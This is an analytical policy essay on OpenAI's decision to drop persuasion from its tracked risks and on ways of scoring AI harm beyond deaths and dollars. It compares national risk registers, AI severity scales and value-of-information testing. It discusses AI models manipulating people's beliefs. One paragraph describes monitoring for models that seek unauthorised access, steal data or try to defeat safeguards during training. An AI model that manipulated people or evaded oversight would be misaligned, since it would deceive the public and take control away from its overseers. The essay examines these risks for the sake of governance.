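OpenAI said in 2025 that it was releasing models more often and therefore needed evaluations it could repeat quickly. Its *Safety* page lists safety documents for new or updated models on October 7 and October 26, 2026, 19 days apart. A study that checks whether attitude changes last a month could not finish in that time.

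A developer could run such a study on one major model and repeat it only when cheaper tests showed a large improvement. OpenAI's framework already allows for this in biology, where laboratory studies supplement automated tests. Ethics also limits what researchers may do to participants, but researchers can test persuasion on small, reversible choices, as Google's study did. Cost and ethics are good reasons to test persuasion less often, but they don't explain why OpenAI names no persuasion test in its assessment of Astra.

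Governments have long employed specialists in weapons and hacking, and some of what they know is secret. OpenAI says it may take feedback from the US government and its partners when deciding which abilities to track, and will consult national security officials about nuclear risks. This could draw attention toward the dangers those officials already study.

But foreign propaganda is also a national security problem. In 2023 OpenAI described a "Critical" persuader as "a powerful weapon for controlling nation-states". In 2025 it dropped nuclear weapons, perhaps the most traditional security concern, from its tracked risks. National security priorities may influence which tests exist, but they can't explain OpenAI's choices by themselves.

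**Political sensitivity.** Suppose persuasion had a threshold and a developer found that its model could move undecided voters eight points toward either candidate. The developer might have to publish that result shortly before an election and explain why it was releasing the model anyway. Each party could accuse it of planning to help the other.

Shyam Krishna, who leads AI policy research at RAND Europe, told Goldman and Kahn that OpenAI might now treat persuasion as a societal and regulatory issue, and that AI's persuasive abilities in politics were "still a contested issue". His comment is compatible with political caution having influenced OpenAI, but OpenAI has not given this as a reason, and an outsider can't tell how much it mattered.

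Commercial pressure is another possible explanation. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, called OpenAI's downgrade of persuasion a mistake given the growing persuasive power of language models, and wondered whether the company was "simply focused on chasing revenues". Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, said competitive pressure drives its decisions more than safety does, though he was objecting to a different part of the framework.

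OpenAI does have an incentive to avoid restrictions on persuasion. Persuasion is useful to advertisers, charities and job applicants, so safeguards against it could annoy far more customers than safeguards against making viruses. But the incentive alone doesn't show that this was OpenAI's motive, and neither critic offered other evidence.

In the same article, Miranda Bogen, who directs the AI governance lab at the Center for Democracy & Technology, made the more careful criticism that it would be troubling if companies gave a risk lower priority just as their systems were approaching it. Her concern looks reasonable, because experiments published after OpenAI's decision found that AI could outperform expert human persuaders. But OpenAI kept its biological and cyber categories as its models approached those thresholds, so it did not give lower priority to every risk that became more serious.

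### Can monitoring replace testing?

OpenAI's own argument is about where safeguards work best. An influence operation needs many messages and often many accounts, so investigators have repeated chances to notice it. A test before release can show that a model writes persuasive messages, but not whether the person requesting them works for a charity or a foreign intelligence service. Investigators, however, can look at what an account does over several weeks.

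This is the best reason for treating persuasion differently, but much of it applies to other dangers. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an online commentary on the 2025 changes, argues that people will probably misuse models for small biological and cyber attacks before large ones. A company that runs a model on its own servers could then notice the misuse and withdraw the model. If that is right, monitoring should reduce the need for biological and cyber tests too.

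A monitoring failure can be harder to recover from in biology than in persuasion. Investigators who miss one pathogen may not get a second chance, because the disease can spread without further help from the model. Someone running an influence operation usually has to keep posting, which gives investigators more chances to catch it. This is a sound reason to put biology first, and it depends on whether people can stop the harm, not on the unit used to measure it.

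It is a weaker reason to skip persuasion tests, since a developer can both test and investigate, as OpenAI does for biology and cyber. Investigators also learn from testing what to look for. If a new model could hold convincing conversations with 10,000 strangers at once, investigators might need to watch for different patterns than they would with a model that mostly writes articles.

Monitoring also offers little protection against an executive who secretly changes a company's chatbot, since he might control the people who do the monitoring.

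The evidence best fits a combination of causes. Persuasion is hard to connect to severe harm in a test, and OpenAI has another way to deal with part of the problem. Defining severe harm in deaths and dollars then gives the company a convenient reason to leave persuasion out. A different unit would remove that reason but would not make the tests easier.

### The promised rewrite

The criteria may change. On August 18, 2026, OpenAI said it was rewriting the *Preparedness Framework* because its models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Most of the document dates from 2023.

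OpenAI's announcement, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), describes a broader approach built on monitoring, alignment and security, but does not mention persuasion. The company's new monitoring system searches for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards. OpenAI estimates that the system adds roughly 20% to the computing needed for the monitored work, so the company is devoting substantial computing power to the danger that a model will misbehave during training or testing.

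OpenAI does not seem to have published the new version of its framework by mid-November 2026. It said in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached a "Critical" level, but when it gave Astra that rating on September 1, it still linked to the April 2025 version. OpenAI's safety page lists no replacement among its posts from October 7 to November 9. On November 18 the company published *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), which describes safety cases and several layers of protection, including sandboxes that restrict what a model can reach.

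OpenAI has revised the Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave and one of the places it moved persuasion to in 2025. The October 2026 version lists human agency among five core values and says models should help users make their own decisions, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*. OpenAI acknowledged that its models do not yet fully follow the new version. Even perfect compliance with such a rule would not show how persuasive a model could be if someone got around it.

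## What ways of scoring harm would treat the domains more evenly?

Several governments already compare pandemics with cyber attacks and threats to democracy by scoring each event on several scales, rather than converting all harm into deaths or money. AI developers and regulators could do the same. Alternatively, they could give each domain its own measure, list the domains that developers must assess, or run the tests whose results are most likely to change a decision.

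### Several scales side by side

The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) lists seven kinds of impact: human welfare, essential services, the economy, behaviour, security, international order and the environment. Assessors imagine the worst plausible version of an event, leaving out highly unlikely extremes. According to the government's *Risk assessment methodology*, they score each kind of impact from 0 to 5 based on its scope, scale and duration. The event then receives an overall impact score from 1 ("minor") to 5 ("catastrophic").

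The middle level of the UK's National Risk Register, "moderate", covers up to 200 deaths, up to 400 casualties and costs in the hundreds of millions of pounds, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings*. New scenarios for cyber attacks on water companies and data centres are rated moderate, while a new pandemic is rated catastrophic. The 2026 register also added interference in democratic processes, which includes intimidating voters, leaking stolen information and damaging the online information space.

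The rule for combining the scores matters as much as the scales. In an earlier version of the register, the UK government took the mean of five scores, so an event that scored 4 on one scale and 0 on the others would have had an overall impact of 0.8. Under the 2026 guide, the most severe consequences drive the overall score, so the same event would score at or near 4. This gives a higher score to any danger that does most of its damage in one way, as a stolen election does.

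The Dutch method has a separate criterion for "violation of the democratic constitutional system", alongside fatalities, costs and disruption of daily life, according to RIVM, the country's public health institute. The *National Risk Assessment of the Kingdom of the Netherlands 2022* (2023), by ANV, a network of Dutch security analysts, has a chapter on foreign subversion of that system.

Norway's civil protection directorate, DSB, gives damage to democracy a numerical score. Its *Risk Analysis at a Societal Level* (2019) describes ten kinds of consequence, each with five levels. The table shows four of the ten kinds.

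| Level | Points | Deaths | Serious injuries or illnesses | Direct financial loss (kroner) | Damage to democracy (average rating) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1–5 | 1–20 | Under 100 million | 1.0–1.3 |
| B | 2 | 6–20 | 21–100 | 100–500 million | 1.4–1.7 |
| C | 4 | 21–100 | 101–300 | 0.5–2 billion | 1.8–2.1 |
| D | 8 | 101–300 | 301–1,200 | 2–10 billion | 2.2–2.5 |
| E | 16 | Over 300 | Over 1,200 | Over 10 billion | 2.6–3.0 |

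Ten billion kroner is roughly $1 billion. Norway scores disruption of daily life on a separate scale, where a power cut lasting three to seven days for 10,001 to 100,000 customers is level C. It also counts permanent falls in share prices as indirect losses, which California's law excludes.

Assessors rate damage to democracy from 0 to 3 on each of four criteria: how far the event threatens the work of elected bodies, threatens other key institutions such as courts and the media, violates the country's basic values, and violates people's personal security. The average of the four ratings determines the level.

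Suppose a covert campaign swings a close Norwegian parliamentary election, and assessors give it 3 for elected bodies, 2 for other institutions, 3 for values and 1 for personal security. The average is 2.25, which is level D and earns 8 points. Norway also scores the public's reaction, rating seven characteristics from 0 to 5 and averaging the highest three. If the highest three are 5 for being deliberate, 4 for being unfamiliar and 4 because people think the authorities should have prevented it, the average is 4.3, which is also level D and brings the total to 16 points.

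The invented pathogen release that killed 60 people and destroyed $0.3 billion of property would get 4 points for deaths and 8 for direct losses. If the public's reaction earned the maximum of 16, the release would total 28. The campaign scores lower, but more than half as much, whereas under a casualty or monetary threshold it scores nothing.

However, 16 points out of 160 is only a "small" consequence in Norway's overall ranking. Even an event that ended elections would score at most 32 points, or "moderate", if its only harms were to democracy and through the public's reaction. A long power cut could score higher by doing some damage on many scales.

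The points also convert different kinds of harm into a common unit, which separate scales seem to avoid. The worst possible damage to democracy scores 16 points, the same as 301 deaths. 30,000 deaths also score 16, because the scale's top level is "over 300". Based on deaths alone, a developer using these levels would have no reason to worry more about a pandemic than about a ferry disaster that kills over 300 people.

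DSB warns that its risk matrix "cannot simply be used" to set priorities. DSB gives no likelihood for deliberate acts, mainly because it can change faster than the likelihood of accidents, so its method cannot rank a terrorist's pathogen, a cyber attack and an influence operation by expected harm. Britain does estimate the likelihood of deliberate acts, but over two years instead of the five it uses for other risks.

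Slow harms remain a problem too. The UK government separates "acute" risks, which are events with a beginning and an end, from "chronic" risks, which weaken a society over many years. It classes the evolving impact of AI as chronic and assesses chronic risks by a different method. A forged recording released the night before an election could appear on the main matrix, but a chatbot's gradual influence on what millions of people believe probably would not.

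### Severity scales designed for AI

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) adapts a method that engineers use for nuclear plants and spacecraft. Assessors trace how a model's abilities could lead to harm, then estimate how likely and how severe that harm would be. The method has six levels of severity, each with equivalents for deaths, financial loss, unemployment, international conflict, environmental damage and social disruption.

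| Level | Deaths, at least | Damage, at least | Social disruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | $10 million | Large protests that disrupt the economy |
| 2 | 20 | $200 million | Riots and violence in several cities |
| 3 | 700 | $7 billion | Widespread rioting, martial law |
| 4 | 40,000 | $40 billion | Severe destabilisation of several states |
| 5 | 3.5 million | $35 trillion | Order breaks down in dozens of countries |
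| 6 | 500 million | $400 trillion | Widespread collapse of civilisation |

The severity of these levels rises steeply enough that a pandemic and a ferry disaster fall at different levels. The levels also cover persuasion and power concentration. One Level 3 example is manipulating information during an emergency, leading to thousands of casualties. A Level 5 example is a model that predicts human behaviour accurately enough to make unprecedented social control and oppression possible.

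But deaths are still the basic unit, because Wisakanto and colleagues set the death figures first and then translated them into the other kinds of harm. They value a death at $10 million in Levels 1, 2, 3 and 5. At that rate Level 4 should start at $400 billion, and one of its examples involves losses of $500 billion, so the listed starting point of $40 billion is probably a mistake.

The translation is much more contentious for politics than for money. The examples of Level 4 include Brexit, so the scale rates a lawful referendum result as being as harmful as 40,000 deaths. Many people who voted for Brexit would count it as a benefit.

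Assessors combine severity with likelihood to get a risk level from 0 to 9. Broad bands make sense when nobody knows the exact probabilities, but they can hide large differences. A Level 3 harm with a 1 in 100 chance and a Level 5 harm with a 1 in 10,000 chance both get a risk level of 6. At the lowest death tolls for those levels, the expected deaths are 7 for the first and 350 for the second.

*AI Harmonics* (2025) ranks affected groups by the severity of the harm to them, without estimating how much worse one group's harm is than another's. It then combines this ranking with how often recorded incidents harm each group. This method could suit discrimination or fraud, which have many recorded incidents, but it would be little help with a deliberate pandemic or an AI-assisted coup, since neither has happened.

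*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) also recommends graded scales for deaths, property damage and economic disruption. It defines intolerable risk broadly enough to include inequality and unwelcome changes to a society's values. It praises the method of Wisakanto and colleagues but warns against relying on it alone, because attention could shift to dangers whose probability can be meaningfully estimated. Other dangers would then get less attention, as persuasion does when harm is measured in deaths and dollars.

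### A separate measure for each domain

A developer could measure harm differently in each domain instead of looking for a common scale, as Raman and colleagues do in their proposed thresholds. For biological and other mass-casualty weapons, a model crosses the threshold if it is substantially more useful to an attacker than the internet, scientific literature and technical manuals. For misinformation, they suggest a significant increase in its spread, judged by how many people it reaches and how many engage with it. They leave the percentages for others to set.

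Reach has the same weakness here as in the Breakout Scale, because a message can reach many people without changing anyone's mind. Lasting attitude change in a high-stakes setting would be a better measure of manipulation. For example, a developer might set its threshold at a 5-point shift in attitudes toward a high-stakes decision, still present a month after the conversation.

A model that moves people by 13 points would cross this threshold if 40% of the effect lasted (5.2 points), but not if 35% did (about 4.6 points). The share of GPT-4o's effect that lasted a month in the British experiments was close to this dividing line, so the result could easily depend on the choice of participants. The 5-point figure is also arbitrary. That isn't a decisive objection, since California's 50 casualties are arbitrary too. Unlike a casualty, though, a 5-point shift might be harmless or even beneficial,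 so the measure also has to specify deception or some other improper method.

With separate measures, a company can set a threshold for manipulation without first converting changes of mind into an equivalent number of deaths. But it then has no common scale for deciding how to divide its testing budget. If it can afford only one large study, it has to choose between testing whether its new model leaves a 5-point change in attitudes and testing whether the model doubles a beginner's chance of making a virus.

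Raman and colleagues suggest starting with the dangers that society is least able to defend against. They would set a firm limit for biological weapons earlier than for cyber attacks, because physical defences usually take longer and cost more than software patches. The rule is harder to apply to manipulation, because platforms can remove fake accounts within hours but there is no equivalent fix for voters who believe a lie.

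### A list of domains that developers must assess

The EU's list of named risks requires developers who sign the Code to consider manipulation, whatever its score. This may do more for a neglected danger than a better scale would, because a scale can only be applied to events that somebody chooses to analyse. Norway had a scale for democratic damage in 2019, but none of the 16 risk areas in that year's national assessment was specifically about influence operations, although "security policy conflicts" might include them.

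Lists are also easy to extend. Britain's register has 87 separate risks, and the government could add interference in democracy without redesigning its scales. Similarly, a regulator could add power concentration to the EU's list without economists first agreeing on a monetary value for democracy.

The weakness of a list is that a developer can satisfy it with very little work. One company might run a six-month experiment on thousands of people while another asks its model 20 questions about propaganda, and both could report that they had assessed manipulation.

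A regulator could set a minimum, such as one experiment on human participants each year for every company with more than 100 million users. That would ensure some depth, but it might also commit companies to a method that soon became outdated. A longer list of domains would leave less money for each. A testing budget of $10 million would provide $2.5 million each for four domains but only $500,000 each for 20, which might be too little for a serious laboratory study. Someone would again have to decide which domains deserved more.

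### Testing where the answer could change a decision

A test is useful to a developer if its result might change what the developer does. If the developer will add the same safeguards whatever the result, the test may still help researchers, but it won't help with that decision. Decision theorists call the expected benefit of knowing more before choosing the *value of information*.

Suppose a developer is 95% sure that its new model could help someone make a known biological weapon, and thinks there is a 30% chance that the model is dangerously manipulative. The table measures all losses in points on an agreed scale. In either domain, safeguards prevent all the harm but cause a loss of 10 points, because they make the model less useful to honest people. A perfect test would show for certain whether the model is dangerous. All the numbers are invented.

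| | Biology | Manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the model is dangerous | 95% | 30% |
| Harm if it is dangerous and has no safeguards | 100 | 30 |
| Expected loss without safeguards | 95 | 9 |
| Loss with safeguards | 10 | 10 |
| Best choice without a test | Add safeguards, losing 10 | Leave them out, losing 9 |
| Expected loss with a perfect test | 95% × 10 = 9.5 | 30% × 10 = 3 |
| Value of the test | 0.5 | 6 |

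The manipulation test is worth 12 times as much as the biology test, even though biology is more likely to be dangerous and would do more harm. The developer already knows enough about biology to add safeguards, so another test would help only in the one case out of 20 where those safeguards are unnecessary.

Manipulation would not always come first. Suppose there is also a 5% chance that the model could help create something far worse than known weapons, with a harm of 1,000 points. Stricter safeguards would prevent this harm but bring a certain loss of 40 points. Without a test, the developer should add them, because the expected loss without them is 50 points. With a perfect test, it would need them only 5% of the time, for an expected loss of 2 points. The test is therefore worth 38 points, more than six times as much as the one for manipulation. The method favours testing where an important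 decision is uncertain, and biology may have plenty of this uncertainty at a higher capability threshold.

No real test is perfect, and a test's value falls quickly as it makes more errors. If the manipulation test caught 70% of dangerous models and wrongly flagged 20% of safe ones, its value would fall from 6 points to 2.8. If it caught half of the dangerous models and wrongly flagged 40% of safe ones, its value would be 0.2. OpenAI's doubts about whether anyone can measure the danger of persuasion would then be a good reason to spend less on the existing tests, and also a reason to pay researchers to develop better ones.

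Existing guidance contains parts of this approach. DSB lists a lack of knowledge among the reasons to choose an event for analysis. Raman and colleagues advise evaluators to collect a larger sample when the range of uncertainty around a result overlaps the threshold. For example, if the threshold is 5 points, a range of 4 to 7 calls for a larger sample, but a range of 1 to 2 does not.

The main weakness is that the calculation requires a probability of danger and a common scale of harm, and both are missing for persuasion. If the harm from manipulation were 3 points instead of 30, safeguards with a burden of 10 points would never be worthwhile, and the test would have no value. A developer could also remove a test's value by refusing to act on the result. No score on Anthropic's influence campaign test triggers safeguards under its policy, so by this method the test has little value for a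 release decision until the company says what score would make it act.

### The case for keeping deaths and dollars

Counts of deaths and dollars leave less room for disagreement than most alternatives. Raman and colleagues say that a threshold should be specific enough for different evaluators with the same resources to reach the same conclusion. Two inspectors who read the same 60 death certificates will both count 60 deaths, but they may score a stolen election differently on Norway's scale. If one gives the campaign 2 instead of 3 for its attack on the country's values, the average falls from 2.25 to 2.0, and the points for damage to democracy fall from 8 to 4.

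A clear measure of harm matters most when someone's money or liberty depends on it. A company needs to know in advance what it must report, and a court needs a rule it can apply. Deaths and dollars are less precise measures when a law concerns future risk, as California's does, because somebody has to estimate how likely the harm is, but everyone still knows which harm is being estimated.

Simple units such as deaths are also harder to apply to ordinary speech. Suppose a newspaper publishes accurate evidence of corruption and forces a prime minister to resign a week before an election. For a while the government cannot do its job properly, so the story could earn points on Norway's scale for damage to democracy. A government that wanted to punish journalists might find such a scale useful, but it would struggle to show that the story had caused 50 deaths.

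Careful definitions can reduce this danger. The House of Lords Library describes a distinction between foreign influence, which is open and may be legitimate, and interference, which is often covert and meant to undermine a country's democracy. A scale for AI could likewise cover only covert or deceptive campaigns, though people would still disagree about which campaigns qualify.

Casualty and dollar thresholds also keep attention on the largest losses. Norway's point system gives 301 deaths the same score as 30,000, and a compulsory list might give a minor danger as much attention as a possible pandemic. A developer that counts deaths is less likely to overlook such differences. But a fixed dollar cutoff doesn't account for a country's wealth. Raman and colleagues point out that damage a rich country could afford may be catastrophic for a poorer one. A loss of $1 billion is about 0.003%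 of America's yearly output, but 10% of the output of a country that produces $10 billion a year.

These arguments are stronger for legal penalties than for deciding what to test. A law that fined companies for "harm to democracy" could lead them to block lawful political discussion. If a law instead required companies to measure how well their models deceive voters and publish the results, it would not forbid any speech, though a company with an embarrassing result might still make its chatbot avoid politics.
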